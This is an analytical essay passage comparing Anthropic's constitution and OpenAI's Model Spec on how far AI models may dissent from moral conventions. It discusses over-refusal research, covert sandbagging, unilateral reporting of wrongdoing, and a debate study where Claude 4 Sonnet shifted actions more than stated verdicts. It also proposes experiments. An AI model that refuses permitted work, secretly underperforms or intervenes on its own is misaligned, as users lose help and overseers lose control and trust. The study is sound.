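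thezvi's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes a passage from the constitution that asks Claude to act as a "transparent conscientious objector". Claude may decline all or part of a task without giving its reasons, but it shouldn't secretly do worse work while implying it's doing its best. When its priorities conflict, not undermining human oversight comes before ethics. The Decoder reports Anthropic's explanation that current models can have flawed beliefs or values, and people need to be able to correct them.

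OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company describes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) as its formal framework for model behavior. The Spec relies more on ranked instructions than on the model's own moral judgment. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, describes an earlier version as a five-level chain of command with specific rules for safety and performance.

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says that no idea is inherently off limits, though instructions for building a bomb remain forbidden. It also says models should give thoughtful answers on politically or culturally sensitive subjects without promoting an agenda. The 2025 text of the Spec told models not to act as enforcers of morality, for example by reporting wrongdoing on their own initiative.

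Both companies therefore permit much more dissent in discussion than in action. The main difference is that Anthropic asks Claude to form moral judgments and be careful about acting on them, while OpenAI puts more weight on who may give the model instructions.

Lazar blames OpenAI's Model Spec for the GPT models' refusals in *Blind Refusal* and considers Anthropic's approach better grounded in moral reasoning. Claude models did distinguish between fair and defective rules better than GPT models, but so did Gemini models, and Lazar notes that Google doesn't publish its approach to post-training. Nobody has compared versions of the same model trained on the Model Spec and on Anthropic's constitution, so the documents may not be the cause of the difference. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude's behavior doesn't always match the constitution's ideals.

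### Is free inquiry with conventional action enough?

A model that questions moral conventions in discussion but follows them in action addresses much of the case both for and against dissent. If it can explain why a common practice may be wrong, people can hear the argument and decide for themselves. A mistaken argument does less damage when the model raises it in a discussion, where someone can reply, than when the model acts on it in a way that is hard to undo. This approach also respects consent, because people still have to be persuaded before they change what they do.

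Inquiry and action are not always easy to separate, though, because much of what a chatbot does is talk. If someone asks whether to report a colleague or whether to end a pregnancy, the answer is both a moral view and advice the person may follow. A model that gave the same unconventional advice to millions of people would influence society even if it never acted on its own.

A model that withholds its conclusions also does little to prevent the stagnation that Kenward and Sinclair fear. Withholding them makes sense when informed people disagree because they have different values, since one company's model shouldn't sway a national debate. It is harder to defend when a large majority holds a poorly supported view. At least when someone asks, a model should explain the best case against that view, which it can do without campaigning.

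As the study of refusals shows, "conventional" can also mean either obeying whoever makes the rules or acting on moral values that most people share. Under the first meaning, the model will refuse to help the censored journalist. Under the second, it can help, because most people think such censorship is wrong. The constitution's appeal to widely shared values suggests the second meaning, so a policy of conventional action doesn't require most of the refusals that Pattison and colleagues criticize.

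The hardest cases are those in which shared values exclude some people. In a slave society, a model with this policy could have told its users that slavery was wrong and still helped a planter sell people, because such sales were conventional. A right to refuse would have let it decline to help, but only if it trusted its own judgment over the convention. Refusing is a safer way to dissent than sabotage or secret interference, because the planter would know about the refusal and could still act without the model. That is a good reason to give models more freedom to decline than to intervene.

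Experiments could test whether models can keep to such a policy. Researchers could give a model a strong argument for an unpopular conclusion, then separately record how it rates the argument, what verdict it gives and what it does in a simulated task. Under the policy, a good argument could change the verdict a lot, but the action should change little unless the model openly declines. In the debates that Geng and colleagues ran, Claude 4 Sonnet instead changed its proposed action more often than its stated verdict. That model predates the 2026 constitution, and later ones may do better.
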